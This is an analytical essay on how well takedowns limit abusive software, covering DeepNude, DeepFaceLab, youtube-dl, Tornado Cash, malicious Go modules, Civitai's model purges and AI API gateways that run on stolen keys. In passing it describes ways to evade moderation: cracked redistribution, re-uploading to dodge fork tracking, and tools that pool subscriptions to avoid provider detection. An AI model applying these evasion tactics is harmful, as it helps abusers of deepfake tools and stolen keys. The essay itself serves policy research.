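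After a project is taken down, anyone can search for surviving copies, but a person who looked for the program, failed to find it and gave up leaves no trace. Most of the published evidence is about copies, so it probably makes removal look less useful than it is.

### DeepNude and its copies

DeepNude's original version was on sale for only a few days. After the technology site Motherboard wrote about the $50 program, its developers withdrew it on 27 June 2019, promised refunds and asked people not to share it. "The probability that people will misuse it is too high," they wrote, according to the BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down*. Poynter (2019) reports that the code had spread online by then.

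After DeepNude's makers withdrew it, users who already had its trained model packaged the model with cracked copies, according to The Register's *DeepNude's makers tried to deep-six their pervy AI app* (2019). This let others install the program even though the cloud server that supplied the model to new copies had gone offline. Programmers also fixed faults and removed the watermark that labelled the images as fake. Five days after the withdrawal, a version more useful to abusers was circulating, and one chat server devoted to the program had more than 20,000 members. Some of the cracked copies contained malware.

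GitHub removed the copies of DeepNude it received reports about. Slashdot's *GitHub Removed Open Source Versions of 'Deepfakes' Porn App DeepNude* quotes the company as saying that it did not proactively monitor uploads. By mid-July, more copies had appeared on GitHub, according to Alptraum's *The Scariest Thing About DeepNude Wasn’t the Software* (2019).

All these reports come from a few weeks when DeepNude was in the news. The case is good evidence that removal by the author fails when many people already have a complete copy. Because journalists had made DeepNude famous before anyone removed it, the case does little to support the idea that takedowns themselves create publicity.

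Many people who want fake nude images no longer need a copy of the software. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reports that one undressing website had 1.98 million visits in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. Its visitors upload a photograph and never see any code. Removing a project from GitHub might inconvenience the operators of such a site, but its customers wouldn't notice.

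### DeepFaceLab after GitHub's 2024 rule

The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), which had complained about DeepFaceLab, celebrated GitHub's rule against tools for sexual deepfakes. NCOSE's *VICTORY! Microsoft’s GitHub Takes Concrete Steps to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse* says that GitHub removed several projects as a result, including DeepFaceLab. But DeepFaceLab's page is still readable on GitHub, with a notice that its owner archived it on 13 November 2024. GitHub may have disabled the project temporarily, or NCOSE may have been wrong.

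GitHub's rule didn't end development of iperov's *DeepFaceLab*, because the last change to the code came in October 2023, six months before GitHub proposed the rule, according to Ecosyste.ms. Ecosyste.ms also lists 10,383 forks as of July 2024. Deleting the GitHub page might not have stopped downloads, because the Windows version was never stored there. The page links to a torrent and two file-storage services for downloads. It now offers a chat channel for discussion and no longer links to the deepfake site.

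That site closed in 2025. 404 Media, a technology news site, quotes a notice on the site saying that a "critical service provider" had ended its service permanently and that lost data made it impossible to continue. The forums, which DeepFaceLab's page had linked to, disappeared along with the videos. Unlike a website, which can close at once when it loses a supplier, a program on a home computer keeps running.

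Training a face-swapping model takes a powerful graphics card, so some people who make deepfakes have relied on Colab, a Google service that runs users' code on Google's machines. The Decoder reports that Google banned the creation of deepfakes on the free version, which had let people use DeepFaceLab and FaceSwap without buying hardware. The ban reached casual users in a way that removing the code would not, but it also stopped students and film-makers who could not afford a graphics card.

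The effect of GitHub's rule on smaller projects is harder to judge. NCOSE (2024) counted 20% more "nudification" projects on GitHub in February 2024 than in May 2023, but both counts predate the rule, so they show only that the number was rising. The simplest test would be to repeat the search now and count how many of the projects are working programs, since ten abandoned copies matter less than one that somebody maintains.

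### What lawful users lose

GitHub removed youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, on 23 October 2020 and restored it on 16 November. People could still get the program from its own website, but its developers had lost the place where they worked together. The Freedom of the Press Foundation pointed out that reporters, newsroom developers and archivists relied on it. GitHub's *Standing up for developers* (2020) also lists people who need to change a video's playback speed and groups that preserve evidence of human-rights abuses among its users.

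The recording industry had argued that youtube-dl broke a digital lock on YouTube's videos. EFF, representing the developers, replied that YouTube sends every visitor's browser a short piece of code that calculates a "signature", and that youtube-dl ran this code as intended. The developers removed references to particular copyrighted videos from the program's tests. GitHub first restored one fork, whose owner had made changes in response to the notice, and then the original project. It promised to offer the project's other forks a way to be restored.

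Besides introducing expert reviews, GitHub promised to contact a project's owner at least twice before removing anything over a claim that it breaks a digital lock. It also said owners could export their issues and proposed changes after a valid takedown, where the law allows. The export matters because a copy made with git contains the code and its history but not the discussions on the host's website. When a host removes a much-copied project, only those discussions may disappear. An honest project loses years of bug reports this way, and an abusive one may lose the instructions and advice that beginners need.

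Removing an author's account can also damage other people's projects. According to *In War and Peace* (2022), a study of how politics affects software, GitHub suspended some Russian accounts after new sanctions. All their changes, bug reports and comments then disappeared from every project they had contributed to. The new lead maintainer of two testing tools for Apple developers got no warning. GitHub later restored the material, but the episode is a good reason to remove an offending project first and suspend the account only if its owner keeps breaking the rules.

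GitHub restricted services for users in certain places in 2019 and lifted the restrictions for some, including Iranians, in 2021. *The Impact of Sanctions on GitHub Developers and Activities* (Fan, Hovhannisyan and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 156,000 profiles and 41 million activity records. It reports that many of the affected developers had found ways to keep working and returned once the restrictions were lifted. These were mostly ordinary programmers who wanted to be on GitHub, so the finding doesn't show that people who make abusive tools would come back.

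### Tornado Cash lost its users, not its code

GitHub removed the Tornado Cash code in August 2022. It restored the code in September after the Treasury clarified that its sanctions didn't stop people from sharing it, as The Block's *GitHub restores Tornado Cash's code in 'read-only' mode* reports. People could read the code on GitHub but not work on it there.

*The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) covers every Tornado Cash deposit and withdrawal on three blockchains up to June 2025. Before the sanctions, Ethereum, the largest of the three, had more than 3,800 deposits and 2,200 withdrawals a week. Within a month of the sanctions, transactions had fallen by more than 90% on all three. The weekly total on Ethereum then settled in the low hundreds and did not recover after the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

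GitHub's removal of the code can't explain the drop in Tornado Cash's use, because the mixer kept running without it and use stayed low after the code returned. More likely causes are fear of punishment and the loss of other users. A mixer hides each deposit among other people's, so it becomes less useful as people leave. A gateway or face-swapping program works just as well for one user as for thousands, so scaring off half its users wouldn't make it worse for the rest. Cristodaro and colleagues also left out clones of Tornado Cash, so they can't say how many of the missing users moved to one.

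### Copies in other places

Taking a project down from a code host may not remove it from the services developers use to install software. Bae and Yagemann (2026) studied this problem for the Go programming language in *Beyond Takedown*. Google runs a server that stores Go modules, which are reusable pieces of code, so that programs that use them will still build if an author deletes something. Attackers had copied legitimate modules, added code that secretly downloaded and ran other software, and published the altered copies under similar names.

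The researchers started with 12.3 million entries in Go's public index, from July 2024 to July 2025. They scanned the code of the 60,232 modules that shared a name with another owner's module and had first appeared in March 2025 or later, and confirmed 2,289 malicious versions. At least 99.4% of the malicious versions that had already disappeared from GitHub could still be downloaded from Google's server.

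After Bae and Yagemann reported their findings, GitHub removed 684 malicious projects and the Go team dealt with 1,377 module versions, so the two companies together achieved much more than GitHub had alone. But nobody had a reason to defend this malware. If GitHub removed a gateway for supporting resale, the people who run a package server might reasonably disagree and keep their copies. The study measured whether modules were available, not how often people installed them.

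Forks cause a similar problem. The notice against Wand-Enhancer reached 102,000 copies because GitHub's records connected them to the original. Some copies lack this connection because someone downloaded the code and uploaded it as a new project, perhaps on GitLab. *The Software Heritage Open Science Ecosystem* (2023), which describes an archive of public source code, cites a finding that counting only forks made with GitHub's fork button could miss between 3.8% and 16% of all forks. The share is probably higher for a program whose users expect a takedown, since they have a reason to avoid the button.

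### Image models after Civitai's restrictions

Civitai tightened its rules twice in the spring of 2025, both times under pressure from payment companies. In April it banned content showing incest, self-harm and certain fetishes, and made content depicting real people harder to find and impossible to earn money from, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It still had to pause card payments from 23 May, 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports.

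The day before that pause, Civitai announced that it would remove all models and images of real people, including innocent ones. A copy of the announcement, *Policy Update* (2025), says the change was "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". Tensor.Art, a rival, then restricted pornographic and celebrity models for the same reason. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that this left the models' creators with few easy hosting options. Payment companies can press several hosts at once, which makes moving to another host less attractive. But they are not accountable to anyone for the lawful material they drive out, and they have no power over a host that doesn't take cards.

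The main measurements of what followed come from Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*. They searched eight model hosts with 99 keywords, used a language model to read the listings, and found 23,947 image models whose listings advertised a harmful purpose. In a check of 500 models, about 12% of the harmful labels were wrong. They counted a purpose as harmful if at least one major host restricts it. Imitations of copyrighted characters made up 38% of the total, and only 935 models, about 4%, depicted real people.

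One of the eight is an archive that copies listings from other hosts and publishes no content policy. Of its harmful models dated April 2025, 79% arrived the day after Civitai's April rules. Every model Wang and colleagues found on the archive was a copy from somewhere else, so this looks more like someone copying Civitai in bulk than like thousands of authors moving on the same day. That casts doubt on their description of it as a migration and their suggestion that the rules influenced where developers chose to publish. Civitai had 451 new harmful models in April and 446 in May, so the April rules don't seem to have deterred many people.

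The researchers also found 997 models on the archive that had disappeared from Civitai, which made up 12% of the archive's harmful models. Calculating the share of banned models that survived would require knowing how many Civitai removed in total. If Civitai removed 1,000, nearly all of them survived on the archive, and if it removed 10,000, about a tenth did. Some of the 997 may also have been deleted by their own creators.

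Before the ban, Hawkins and colleagues found almost 35,000 models of real people, only about 200 of them on Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users moved more than 5,000 there after the ban. That is roughly one in seven of the earlier total. Wagner and Cetinic note that others may survive on people's own computers, in private channels or on other platforms. Still, if most of the models are no longer on a large public site, a schoolboy looking for one has a harder search than in 2024.

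Models moved to an archive still depend on large hosts. The archive stores few files itself and mainly uses Hugging Face for storage. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of its model files to 942 collections there, uploaded by 424 accounts. Most of the collections had no description, which makes them harder to notice on a site that relies heavily on users' reports. Hugging Face could therefore disable much of the archive by acting against a few hundred accounts.

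Hosts could also share digital fingerprints of the models they ban, as Wang and colleagues recommend. A fingerprint can identify exact copies, but not a file that has been changed even slightly. Some authors already rely on other hosts' moderation to protect their work. Four of them put 107 politically sensitive Chinese phrases into their descriptions, so that a copy on a strictly moderated Chinese site might trigger its filters.

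People can also use banned models without downloading them, through companies that run them on request. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 of the harmful models on two such services, and 1,517 of these matched entries from the archive. Unlike an archive, these companies can check and refuse individual requests.

### Programs that need constant upkeep

DeepFaceLab received its last update in 2023 and still works because it runs entirely on the user's computer. An AI gateway depends on outside providers, which retire models, change request formats and close accounts that look shared. Abandoned copies of a gateway should therefore eventually stop working, so taking down a gateway project should be more disruptive than taking down a tool like DeepFaceLab.

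A calculation with invented figures shows when that would be true. Suppose 1,000 people use each kind of program and 50 more would start using it every month, but a removal turns away 40% of those newcomers. At the end of the year, a provider's change stops old copies of the gateway from working, and only operators who find a maintained fork can continue.

| | Finished program | Gateway, if 70% find a fork | Gateway, if 95% find a fork |
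|---|---|---|---|
| Users after a year without removal | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Users after a year with removal | 1,360 | 952 | 1,292 |
| Reduction | 15% | 40% | 19% |

The advantage of removing a gateway nearly disappears if almost every operator finds a fork, as most relay operators probably would.

The case of OAI Reverse Proxy, the program behind many of the proxies that run on stolen keys, suggests that someone will maintain the copies after a project is taken down. Its public repository was on a smaller code host than GitHub, with copies on GitHub and elsewhere. Sysdig found a proxy on Hugging Face's servers that ran on one of the forks. The fork's author added R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, one day after its release on 20 January 2025. Removing the original repository at that point would not have delayed this fork.

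Other evidence suggests that people often repair such programs only when they break. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined how open-source applications responded when providers withdrew AI models. Anthropic gave 62 days' notice before shutting down Claude Sonnet 4, but 79% of the switches to another model came after the shutdown. Longer notice greatly reduced this share. The figures cover only applications that switched, so they exclude any that stopped working for good. Replacing a model's name is also a small job, and in many gateways an operator can do it in the settings without waiting for a new release.

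Removal should hurt tools for pooling personal subscriptions more than general gateways, because pooling tools need continued maintenance to avoid detection by providers. But relay services already sponsor CLIProxyAPI, so they could pay someone to maintain a fork of it.

A takedown demand achieves even less when the project stays up. In 2023 OpenAI told the developer of gpt4free, a program that gives people free access to commercial models through other websites, to take it down. The program needs frequent repairs because the websites' operators close the loopholes it uses. It stayed on GitHub, where contributors could keep making those repairs, and had about 66,000 stars in 2026.

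None of these cases is a direct test, since no host removed the proxy or gpt4free and then let researchers count how many users stopped. youtube-dl also needs frequent updates to keep up with video sites, but it was taken down for only 24 days. A direct test would compare relays that ran on a removed gateway with relays on a similar one that stayed up, and count how many of each still worked after the provider's next change.

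Lawful operators also need maintained software. If a host removed a general gateway such as One API, a careful hospital using it would still need security fixes but would not rush to install a stranger's fork. A relay operator with only stolen keys to lose might install the fork the same day, so the hospital could be without a safe version for longer than the relay. Removing a separate tool for pooling subscriptions would not cause this problem.
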